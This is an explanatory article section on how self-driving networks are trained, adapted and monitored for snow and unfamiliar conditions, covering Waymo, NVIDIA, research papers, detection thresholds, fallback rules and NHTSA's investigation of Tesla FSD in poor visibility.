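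This ranking suggests that the look of a snowy road may be easier for a car to handle than the changes in driving that snow requires, at least if its network has good pretrained features and its lens is clean. The tested models were weakest when they had to behave differently, and a car in snow has to follow wheel tracks, slow down and stop for drifts. As far as the published descriptions show, none of these scores includes any loss of grip.

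## Training for conditions the car has rarely or never met

The most direct way to prepare a network for snow is to train it on recordings of people driving in snow. Unlike summer recordings, these show white roads and drivers who slow down, brake early and follow the wheel tracks. But most places get little snow, and dangerous moments are rare even in places that get a lot.

### Collecting winter driving

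Waymo says it has driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It sorts winter roads into types such as icy, slushy, lightly dusted and well ploughed. Sorting helps engineers find gaps in the driving data, because 50,000 miles in snow, for example, could include 45,000 on ploughed highways and almost none on ice. Waymo doesn't give the mileage for each type.

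Recording 50,000 miles at an average of 30 mph would take about 1,700 hours, more than 20 times the 72 hours NVIDIA had recorded by 2016. That is probably plenty for learning to follow a snowy lane, but not for learning about rare events. If a lorry slides across the road once every 10,000 miles, the recordings will contain about five examples.

Nor would 50,000 miles show that a car is safe in snow. Even if it never failed, its true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as:

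highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ distance driven without a failure

A car that drives 50,000 miles without a fault could still average one serious failure every 17,000 miles, a distance many American drivers cover in less than two years.

Waymo's newest system draws on over 100 million miles of driverless operation, and tens of thousands of snowy miles would be less than 0.1% of that. Engineers can partly compensate by using the snowy examples more often in training, as NVIDIA did with examples of curved roads. But if the data includes only five examples of a lorry sliding, repeating them doesn't give the network any new ones to learn from.

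Waymo also uses closed tracks, where it says it teaches the system to recognise and respond to extreme situations such as losing traction on ice. Recordings from public roads contain few skids, because no responsible safety driver would cause one there on purpose.

The company describes its software as one system for all its cities. If every car runs the same network, training on snow from Michigan benefits all of them at once. This could be an advantage over human drivers, who can't share experience this way. But training on Michigan's snow may not prepare a car for a steep street in another city. Training for one setting can also slightly reduce performance in another. For example, Mallak and Maalouf's network got slightly worse in snow when it was trained on extra city drives.

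All of this is Waymo's own account, and it doesn't include figures on how much the winter miles improved its cars' driving.

### Adding snow to lidar scans

Simulation lets engineers work on driving in snow at any time of year. Waymo, for example, simulated a snowy Bourbon Street after New Orleans had what the company calls a once-in-100-year snowfall.

In 2022, Martin Hahner and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an early method for adding simulated snowfall to real lidar scans made in clear weather. Their program scatters flakes at random around the sensor and works out how much of each laser beam they block. It then compares the echo from the flakes with the echo from the object behind them.

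Suppose a flake 3 metres away blocks 1% of a beam aimed at an equally reflective car 60 metres away. An echo weakens with the square of the distance, so the two echoes compare like this:

flake: 0.01 ÷ 3² ≈ 0.0011

car: 0.99 ÷ 60² ≈ 0.0003

The flake's echo is about four times as strong as the car's, so the program moves the point from the car to the flake. Nobody has to label the snowy scan, because the cars are in the same places as in the clear scan.

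Detectors trained on these altered scans did better in real snowfall than detectors trained only on clear scans. But the alteration adds no snow to the cars themselves. Yang and Bos found that cars in heavier snow returned more lidar points, probably because of the snow on their bodywork, and adding flakes to the air doesn't reproduce that effect. The altered scans also still show cars being driven as they are in clear weather.

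### Generating whole scenes

A world model for driving is a network that generates what the sensors would record next, depending on what the car does. In February, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

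Engineers can control a scene with a written description, such as "snowy" or "night". They can specify the road layout, the traffic lights, how other road users behave and what the simulated car does. They can also start from an ordinary dashcam video, which the model converts into the images and lidar data a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a snow-covered street lined with palm trees.

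Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive produce broken images when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. A generated scene can continue wherever the car goes, so it is better suited to closed-loop practice. Waymo says long scenes are harder to keep stable and has made a more efficient version of the model for them.

Waymo uses scenes generated by Genie 3 to train its technology on unusual situations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo's announcement shows what the model can generate, but not whether cars trained in generated snow drive better in real snow. Zeng and Dong warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving in a closed loop, where the car's actions affect what it encounters next.

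### Why generated snow may have the wrong grip

Videos show clearly what snow looks like, but they reveal much less about friction, because most drivers stay well below the limit of their tyres' grip. For example, a car needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.14 to take a bend of 50 metres radius at 30 km/h. Its motion in a video could therefore look the same on packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, as on dry asphalt, with 0.8. A video of a car sliding reveals more, but it rarely comes with a record of the car's exact speed, its tyres or the road temperature.

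Suppose an engineer asks for a snowy street, and the simulator shows one but still moves the car as if μ were 0.8. From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 12 metres instead of the 49 it would need on snow. A network that practises there will learn to brake far too late on roads that look snowy. This could be worse than no practice in snow, because the network might otherwise have slowed down on an unfamiliar white road.

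Waymo's announcement doesn't mention tyre grip. Engineers can calculate the car's motion with a separate vehicle model and set the friction themselves, but they need a value that matches the road surface in the images. Measurements from a closed track could help them choose realistic values. For a dark, shiny road that could be wet or icy, they could run the same scene several times with different values. If the images give no clue to the grip, the network can only learn to leave enough room for the worst case, so it will drive slowly on many roads that are only wet.

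### Adjusting a network while it drives

Recorded, simulated and generated examples of snow all have to be prepared before the drive. Test-time adaptation instead changes the network during the drive, without anyone supplying the right answers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts perception and planning together.

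The method changes only the numbers that scale and shift the signals in certain layers. In UniAD, these are about 30,000 of 132 million adjustable numbers, or 0.02%. Fang and colleagues report an average of 0.11% for the six models they measured, but the average calculated from their own counts is about 0.01%.

To tell whether a change helps, the method first measures how uncertain the network's perception is:

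uncertainty = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Here q is the probability the network gives to an answer, for example that a shape is a car. The uncertainty is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.20 when q is 0.95. Snow on the image tends to push q towards 0.5. Reducing the uncertainty makes perception more decisive, but it can also make the network more certain of a wrong answer.

The method therefore adds a check on planning. It returns to the previous moment's images, works out where the network would have planned for the car to be now, and compares that with where the car actually is:

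total = average uncertainty + (planned position − actual position)²

At each step, the method calculates a small change to the network's numbers that should reduce the total. It keeps each number within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values, so the network can't drift far in one step. Then it reruns the previous moment with the changed numbers and accepts them only if the planned position is closer to the actual one. The process takes about 20 milliseconds on average, and 47 for UniAD.

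### How much adaptation recovered in simulated snow

Fang and colleagues tested six driving networks on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, after adding artificial snow to the camera images. They measured how much of the loss the method recovered:

recovery = (error in snow − error after adapting) ÷ (error in snow − error in clear images)

UniAD's planned path was on average 0.94 metres from the human driver's with clear images, 1.18 metres with snow and 1.13 metres after adapting, so adapting recovered about 21% of the lost accuracy. Across the six networks, the average recovery was 26.0% for path accuracy and 19.9% for collisions, meaning planned paths that would have hit something.

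One network, ST-P3, considerably raised the average recovery in collision rate. Its collision rate in snow, which had been by far the highest of the six, fell from 6.6% to 3.4%, a recovery of 63%. The other five recovered only 11% on average. The highest path recovery, 41%, came from a network that had initially lost only about a centimetre of accuracy.

These were open-loop tests, in which a human had driven the car, so the planning check compared the network's planned position with the human's actual one. In effect, the method received correct answers from a good driver a moment late. When a network drives, the car's position results from the network's own plan. If the plan leads towards a ditch and the car follows it accurately, the planned and actual positions match and the check detects nothing. On ice, they would differ once the car slid, but a network that adapts to predict the slide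 may still not prevent it.

The check also needs an accurate measurement of the car's position. When Fang and colleagues added large errors to UniAD's measured position and heading, along with blurred images, the gain in path accuracy disappeared. Slipping wheels could cause a similar problem if a car estimates its movement from their rotation.

A more realistic test used real differences between cities instead of artificially damaged images. A network trained only on drives in Boston had to plan paths in three districts of Singapore. The method recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy, depending on the district. Singapore has no snow, so the test didn't cover snowy roads.

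Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, with random image noise instead of snow. All five models had better driving scores after adapting. TransFuser++ had collisions on four routes instead of seven, but SparseDriveV2 still had them on eight. Where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

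Adaptation also takes time. Fang and colleagues tracked its effect over time in three networks, and none improved in the first five frames of a scene. A car leaving a tunnel into a snowstorm would therefore get no help from adaptation at first.

### Learning from a list of earlier decisions

In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) leave the network's internal numbers unchanged. Once a second, a large language model receives a description of the lane, the car's speed, nearby vehicles and the weather. It chooses to accelerate, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. A separate planner turns the choice into a path.

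The language model also gives each decision a reward. In one example, it chose to accelerate on a slightly wet, empty road and rated that decision 0.76 out of 1. The software adds earlier decisions and their rewards to the next request, along with an instruction to get the highest total reward. With this method, called in-context reinforcement learning, the model can change its behaviour in response to rewards because they are part of its input.

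The tests took place in CARLA, with a highway junction on one map and a left turn at a crossroads on another. The safety score is based on the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. It is 1 if that time is above a threshold, and otherwise the time divided by the threshold. Khurram and colleagues compared their method with the same language model without stored rewards, and with other ways of improving the model's answers, such as picking the best of three or having the model criticise and revise its own answer.

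| Safety score with three times the normal traffic | No stored rewards | Stored rewards | Best of three | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway junction, clear | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Highway junction, severe weather | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left turn, clear | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Left turn, severe weather | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In severe weather, stored rewards raised safety from 0.37 to 1.00 at the junction, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 at the left turn. The simpler methods did as well or slightly better in both cases.

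The scores also provide little evidence about the effect of weather. Without stored rewards, the language model was safer in severe weather than in clear weather on both maps, so heavy traffic was probably the main difficulty. The description lists nearby vehicles, so bad weather can't hide them. The example that Khurram and colleagues print has fog, rain and wind but no snow.

Learning from rewards would be harder on a slippery road, where the first bad result may be a crash. Before then, a car can drive gently on ice for a long time with good results, each of which reinforces driving at the same speed.

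### Driving models with general knowledge

Jackknifed lorries and children on sledges are rare even in large collections of driving recordings, but common in the text and pictures on the internet. A vision-language-action model learns from such general material before it is trained to drive. NVIDIA argues that rare, complex situations are the hardest part of driverless operation, and that handling them requires reasoning about cause and effect. NVIDIA (2026) promised cars with "humanlike judgment" when it announced its Alpamayo family of open models in January.

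NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. The model receives images from two front cameras and the car's recent movements. It first outputs a short explanation of a driving decision based on something in the scene, such as slowing down because of a stop sign. A separate part of the model then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA's training and test data cover 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and in various weather, and 700,000 video clips have written explanations.

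In an open-loop test on difficult cases, NVIDIA compared this model with one that output only a path. Explaining first reduced the path error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or about 12%. The reduction was less than 5% in ordinary cases, which supports the idea that reasoning helps most in unusual ones. But each model produced six paths per case, and only the best one was scored. The test also combined many kinds of difficult cases, so the 12% doesn't measure the improvement on snow specifically.

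NVIDIA has written that open-loop tests are no longer sufficient for models like this. In its closed-loop test of 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, down from 17%. Near-collisions fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. A score that counts only near-collisions the car was responsible for hardly changed, rising from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres between incidents.

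Both models had the same general training, so these tests measure the benefit of explaining, not of general knowledge. Mallak and Maalouf's network with pretrained image features is better evidence for general knowledge, since it succeeded on 99% of snowy runs without any winter driving in its training. NVIDIA also cites Poutine, another vision-language-action model, which won a 2025 Waymo challenge for camera-based driving.

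Waymo, too, has described a foundation model for its cars that uses Google's Gemini to help interpret rare scenes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, which has three times as many adjustable numbers as earlier versions and can use cameras all around the car. The company claims the model predicts paths better in rare situations. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company released the model's adjustable numbers on August 4, 2026, so other researchers can now test that claim.

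### When the explanation and the driving don't match

A model can explain a situation well and still drive badly. For example, it could output "the road is icy, so slow down" and keep going at the same speed. When NVIDIA gave Alpamayo-R1 further training that rewarded only the quality of its explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%, and the paths became slightly less accurate. When NVIDIA also rewarded paths that matched the explanations, the share rose to 85% and the paths became more accurate than before.

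A model may also make little use of its cameras. He, Lu and colleagues tested this on Impromptu-VLA, a publicly available driving model, by damaging or removing its images (*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, 2026). The model still received the car's current state and three seconds of its past movement. With no images, its path error in an open-loop test rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. This looks much like the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

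Images made more difference in closed-loop tests built around likely crashes. Removing them lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one scene, the car slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had an image, but drove on without one. Reducing the detail in the image by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did. This result is worrying because snow usually leaves a car with a poor image rather than none.

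Even with perfect images, the model collided in 77% of these tests. Removing the images raised the rate only slightly, to 79%, while the 90% reduction in detail raised it to 85%. He and colleagues tested only one model, with about 3 billion adjustable numbers, so their results may not apply to Alpamayo or to Waymo's system. But SimLingo, which also builds on a vision-language model, usually hit the people walking in its lane in Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests.

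General training clearly helps networks recognise unfamiliar scenes. The evidence that it helps them choose the right action is weaker, and that is where the models' performance dropped the most in those tests. General training also can't measure a road's grip. A model may have learned from text that bridges freeze before other roads, which is a good reason to slow down near one, but it can't learn the next bridge's friction coefficient that way.

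### What a teenager knows before the first lesson

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but a machine with thousands of hours of recordings still has trouble. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this comparison in a 2022 paper, putting the teenager's learning time at about 20 hours. He took it as a sign that machines lack the general understanding of the world that people bring to a new task.

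A 17-year-old who has been awake for 15 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours, more than the 80,000 hours of driving NVIDIA collected for Alpamayo-R1. In that time, they have learned to judge distances, recognise objects from any angle and guess what other people are about to do. They have probably crossed thousands of roads and spent years watching traffic from the passenger seat. If they grew up with cold winters, they have also slipped on ice. Driving lessons then teach them the controls and the traffic rules, and give them a good deal of practice.

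Counting only the hours at the wheel therefore makes the machine look unfairly bad at learning to drive. It is also misleading about lane-following, which ALVINN learned in five minutes, though only for one kind of road. The machine is at a disadvantage in everything else a driver has to do.

The comparison shows that a driver who already has the right knowledge needs few hours of driving, which is a reason to expect general training to reduce the amount of winter driving a network needs. But today's general training may not contain the right knowledge. A network can learn about ice from videos and text, but a teenager may have felt a foot slide on it.

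It also doesn't follow from this argument that 20 hours are enough for snow. Someone who took all their lessons in summer has never had to stop on a slippery hill, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones even on dry roads. Society accepts this partly because each new driver makes their own mistakes. But a fault in a shared network can affect every car in the fleet at the same time.

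A sensible teenager who has never driven in snow tries the brakes on an empty street first, drives slowly, or stays at home.

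## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

A car can respond with the same caution only if one of its systems detects that the road has become unfamiliar or dangerous. The network that steers the car doesn't detect this by itself.

### Why a network always has an answer

A steering network multiplies the numbers in an image by its own internal numbers, adds up the results, and repeats this layer by layer until one number is left, the steering angle. It can do this for any image of the right size, and the angle doesn't show whether the image was familiar.

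Networks that choose between options, such as "car" and "no car", also output a probability for each. They compute a score for each option, z₁ and z₂, and convert the gap between the scores into a confidence:

confidence in option 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)))

A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula has no term for how many similar images the network trained on. If an unfamiliar image strongly activates the network's pattern detectors, the gap widens and the confidence rises. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera image can be scaled that far, but the proof shows that confidence need not fall as images become less like the training data.

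Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because every training image is labelled with a right answer and "none of these" is usually not one of the available labels. Engineers therefore add a separate check.

### Redrawing the camera image

In the early 1990s, Pomerleau developed a way to detect when ALVINN was on an unfamiliar road, called input reconstruction reliability estimation. He added 960 outputs to the network, one for each value in the camera image, and trained it to redraw the image from the same hidden units that determined the steering. There were so few hidden units that they could store only what the training images had in common, such as where the edges of the road were. On an unfamiliar road, the redrawn image therefore didn't match the camera image.

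The software compared the two images like this:

r = (average of I × R − average of I × average of R) ÷ (σ_I × σ_R)

I is the brightness of a point in the camera image, R is its brightness in the redrawn image, and σ_I and σ_R measure how much the brightness varies within each image. If both images have the same pattern of light and dark, r is 1. Pomerleau found that r was a good guide to how well the network was steering. He also ran networks trained on different kinds of road side by side and used r to choose which one should steer.

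A lorry parked beside the road can cause a false alarm by spoiling the redrawn image, even though it doesn't change where the road goes. Larger modern networks can often redraw images unlike any they trained on, so a good copy doesn't prove that the road is familiar.

### Comparing several networks

Engineers can also train several networks on the same recordings, starting each from different random numbers. The training data pushes the networks towards nearly the same answer on familiar roads, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones because the data didn't train them to agree there.

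Suppose five networks output steering angles of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 degrees in a dry bend, a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees. In the same bend under snow, they output −2, 0, 1, 4 and 7 degrees, and the standard deviation rises to 3.2 degrees. An alarm triggered by a standard deviation above 1 degree would go off only in the snow.

This method fails when all the networks are wrong in the same way. If NVIDIA had trained five copies of PilotNet on its closed course in Las Vegas, all five might have learned to steer by the banners, and they could have agreed while following a banner that somebody had moved. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

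### Measuring the distance from the training data

A network's last layers describe each image with a list of numbers, its features. Engineers can run all the training images through the network and record the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each feature. During a drive, the software then calculates how far the features f of a new image are from those averages:

d² = Σ ((f − μ) ÷ σ)²

Suppose the only features are brightness and edge strength. In training, brightness averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and edge strength averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A snowy image with a brightness of 0.8 and an edge strength of 0.2 has a d² of 25 + 4 = 29, compared with an average of 2 for the training images. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

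Comparing an image's features with their average across the training images can miss unfamiliar conditions. If half the training images show bright days and half show dark nights, an image taken at dusk lies close to the average even though the network never trained at dusk. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images avoids this problem, but the car must then store and search many more examples. Neither method can detect a difference that the features don't capture.

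### Unfamiliar is different from dangerous

All of these detectors measure how unusual an image is, which is only loosely related to whether the car can drive there. Mallak and Maalouf's network with pretrained image features succeeded on 99% of its snowy runs without any winter training. A detector that flagged every snow-covered road would almost always have stopped that car unnecessarily, at least in a simulator with normal grip. Black ice causes the reverse problem when it looks like an ordinary wet road, because the image is familiar and the detector gives no warning.

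### False alarms and misses

Every detector needs a threshold, and moving it to reduce missed detections increases false alarms, and vice versa. In a hypothetical example, a car drives for 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. It can't handle the conditions in 10 of those minutes but can in the other 9,990.

| Threshold | Bad minutes detected | Bad minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were needed |
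|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 500 | 2% |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 100 | 7% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

With the low threshold, the car raises a false alarm every 20 minutes. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the car slow down for a few seconds, but not if it makes the car stop on the highway. The low threshold is the best of the three if a miss does more than 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the high one is best if a miss does less than 45 times as much. A team therefore can't choose a threshold until it has decided how the car will respond to an alarm.

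The same detector is more useful in a snowier place. If the car couldn't handle 1,000 of the 10,000 minutes, the detector would catch 900 of them at the low threshold and raise 450 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, which is sometimes a serious danger. The trucking magazine Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, reports on a US investigation into Freightliner trucks that braked for obstacles that weren't there. Some of the 18 complaints described trucks stopping completely in the travel lane. In another case, the US road-safety agency NHTSA spent four years examining unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed the case in July, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).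 These systems were reacting to supposed obstacles rather than unfamiliar conditions, but their engineers face the same choice of threshold.

### Planning for the worst of several networks

After a car detects unfamiliar conditions, it still has to choose a path. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used disagreement between networks both to detect such conditions and to choose the path. Each network in their group, or ensemble, scores a possible path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

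Suppose three networks score two paths into a snowy bend, where a higher score is better. Keeping the same speed gets −1, −1 and −7, and slowing down gets −4 from all three. Keeping the same speed has the better average, −3 compared with −4. But a worst-case planner compares the lowest score for each path, so it chooses to slow down, because −4 is better than −7. The networks' disagreement, measured by the variance of their scores, is 8 for keeping the same speed and 0 for slowing down.

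Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on road shapes and traffic that the town didn't have. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Test (runs per method) | CIL | Single network | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70) | 66% | 74% | 84% | 87% |
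| Hills (40) | 60% | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town (110) | 5% | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts (50) | 20% | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Both ensembles beat the single network in all four tests. The standard errors reached 23 points in the busy town, however, so the exact gains are uncertain and neither ensemble is clearly better than the other. How the scores were combined mattered more than having several networks. Another ensemble, which chose the path with the best score from any one of its networks, succeeded on only 6% of the roundabout runs. That was worse than the single network, though even the best method failed on more than half of those runs.

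The group then examined whether disagreement within the ensemble could warn of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the measurements from four seconds before each one. Disagreement was a useful warning sign, but the single network's score for its path was not. This fits the tendency of networks to assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

Four seconds is a short warning on snow. At 50 km/h, the car travels 56 metres in that time. A driver who takes one second to react has 42 metres left, but braking to a stop on packed snow takes 49 metres.

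In a further version, the car hands control to an expert whenever the networks' disagreement passes a threshold, and the networks then train on what the expert did. This is like DAgger, except that the expert only has to help when the networks disagree. The success rate rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is always ready to take over, whereas a human driver may be distracted. Filos and colleagues also warn that networks updated this way can forget what they learned before.

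The experiments included no unfamiliar weather. They also assumed that the car always had an accurate estimate of its position and a controller that could follow the chosen path. On ice, all the networks might agree on a path that the tyres can't follow.

More recent evidence from cars on sale is less encouraging. Yang, Ding and colleagues found that the dashboards in the cars they studied often didn't show when the car had lost track of the lane. Carmakers don't publish how these warnings work, so the cause may be cautious thresholds, weak detectors or a decision not to bother the driver.

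### Monitoring the operational design domain

A simpler approach is to check the weather instead of the network. The maker sets numerical limits for the operational design domain, and the car compares its measurements with them. It can estimate visibility from the greatest distance at which its cameras and lidar detect objects, and rain from a windscreen sensor. A thermometer measures the air temperature, and wheel slip gives some indication of the road surface. A maker might allow its cars to drive only if visibility is at least 150 metres and, when the road is wet, the temperature is above 3°C.

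The temperature rule could keep a car off black ice even when the camera image looks familiar. Engineers and regulators can also read and debate such rules, which they can't do with a distance in feature space.

But the limits cover only conditions that somebody listed, which may not include low sun on wet ice, a burst water main or smoke from a brush fire. Some quantities are also hard to measure. A car seldom gets a good reading of friction in gentle driving, and if it estimates visibility from its cameras alone, the check depends on the sensors it is meant to check. Using both approaches makes sense because measured limits can detect known dangers that look ordinary, and novelty detectors can detect strange scenes that nobody listed.

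### What the rules require at the limit

UN Regulation No 157 sets the international rules for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that lets the driver stop watching the road but not sleep. It requires carmakers to have a strategy for weather that shortens the sensors' range, such as slowing the car, keeping the system from switching on or handing control back to the driver.

When the system reaches a limit, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded ten seconds after the request began, the system can start a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop. After a severe fault, the system can start the manoeuvre sooner. Braking should not normally exceed 4 m/s².

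Snow makes these numbers harder to meet. The regulation now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. At that speed, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. Packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 limits braking to about 2 m/s², which doubles the braking distance to 332 metres.

SAE's taxonomy is a set of definitions rather than a law, and it doesn't specify how many seconds a Level 3 driver has to respond. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. SAE's definition of that condition allows the car to stop in its current lane or move out of traffic, although one can be far more dangerous than the other.

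### Slowing down

The mildest fallback is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that the sensors can cover. With a reaction time t, the highest safe speed v satisfies:

vt + v² ÷ (2μg) = distance the car can see

If that distance is 50 metres and t is one second, the limit is 76 km/h on dry asphalt, 44 km/h on packed snow and 32 km/h on ice. Slowing down keeps the passengers moving, and a false alarm delays them only a little.

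The calculation depends on using the right friction coefficient. A car driving at 44 km/h, a speed chosen for packed snow, would need 88 metres to stop on ice. Slowing down also doesn't help a car that can't find the road, and a very slow car on a fast highway endangers the traffic behind it.

### Handing over to a human

A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do this in non-emergency situations. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled over 700 metres before taking control.

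The car has to keep driving safely during that time, in the conditions it has just found too difficult. This works if it asks early, for example because a forecast shows snow 10 km ahead, but works badly when a lorry throws slush over the windscreen.

With driver assistance, no waiting time should be necessary because the human is supposed to be watching already, but the car needs to check that they are. Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera for this since 2024. According to the company's manual, cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Poor light inside the car often comes with poor visibility outside, so the check may be missing when the driver is most likely to have to take over.

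### Asking remote staff

Driverless cars can contact a person in an office for help. Waymo has said that its remote staff respond to the car's requests for help and can suggest a path, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This works for a stationary car that can't determine whether it may drive around a fallen branch, but not for a skid, which is over before anyone can respond.

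Remote staff also depend on the car's sensors. If ice covers the cameras, the person in the office can't see the road either.

Bad conditions affect many cars at once. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour to remote staff, and each takes a minute to answer, about 17 people are busy at any moment. A snowstorm that produces ten times as many requests would keep about 167 busy. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but a sudden rise in requests for confirmation caused a backlog that added to the congestion.

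### Stopping

Stopping is the last resort, and its safety depends on where the car stops. Snowbanks may fill the hard shoulder, and a car left in the lane can block a snowplough or an ambulance. Floods have also stranded robotaxis.

Other drivers may not see a stopped car in time to avoid it. A driver travelling at 100 km/h on packed snow who first sees the car 150 metres ahead would still hit it at about 60 km/h, after a one-second reaction and full braking. Warning lights help, but they don't always prevent a crash. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving engaged, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

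The manoeuvre that leads to the stop can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is usually safer than staying in the lane, but here the system had misclassified the collision.

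A fallback also needs something to trigger it. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulation, the networks that drove into a blocked road could easily have stopped, but nothing in their output indicated that they should.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so its fallback is the person behind the wheel. When Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

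On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a crash that killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its report of the crash with NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com, identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y. The other three crashes involved Model 3s, and one report alleged an injury.

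NHTSA had found nine crashes by the time it closed this stage on March 18, 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed additional crashes in similar environments, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

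Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported as a result.

On the same day, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and investigators are also examining six more recent incidents. In its opening document, NHTSA raises concerns about the detection system both as Tesla first released it and after the update. The agency did not yet have information on which cars had received the update, or when.

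On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a real warning.

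Some of NHTSA's requests concern the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. The agency asks for the detection system's thresholds and for counts of its correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks about any change since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the change led to more misses. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of driving by cameras alone.

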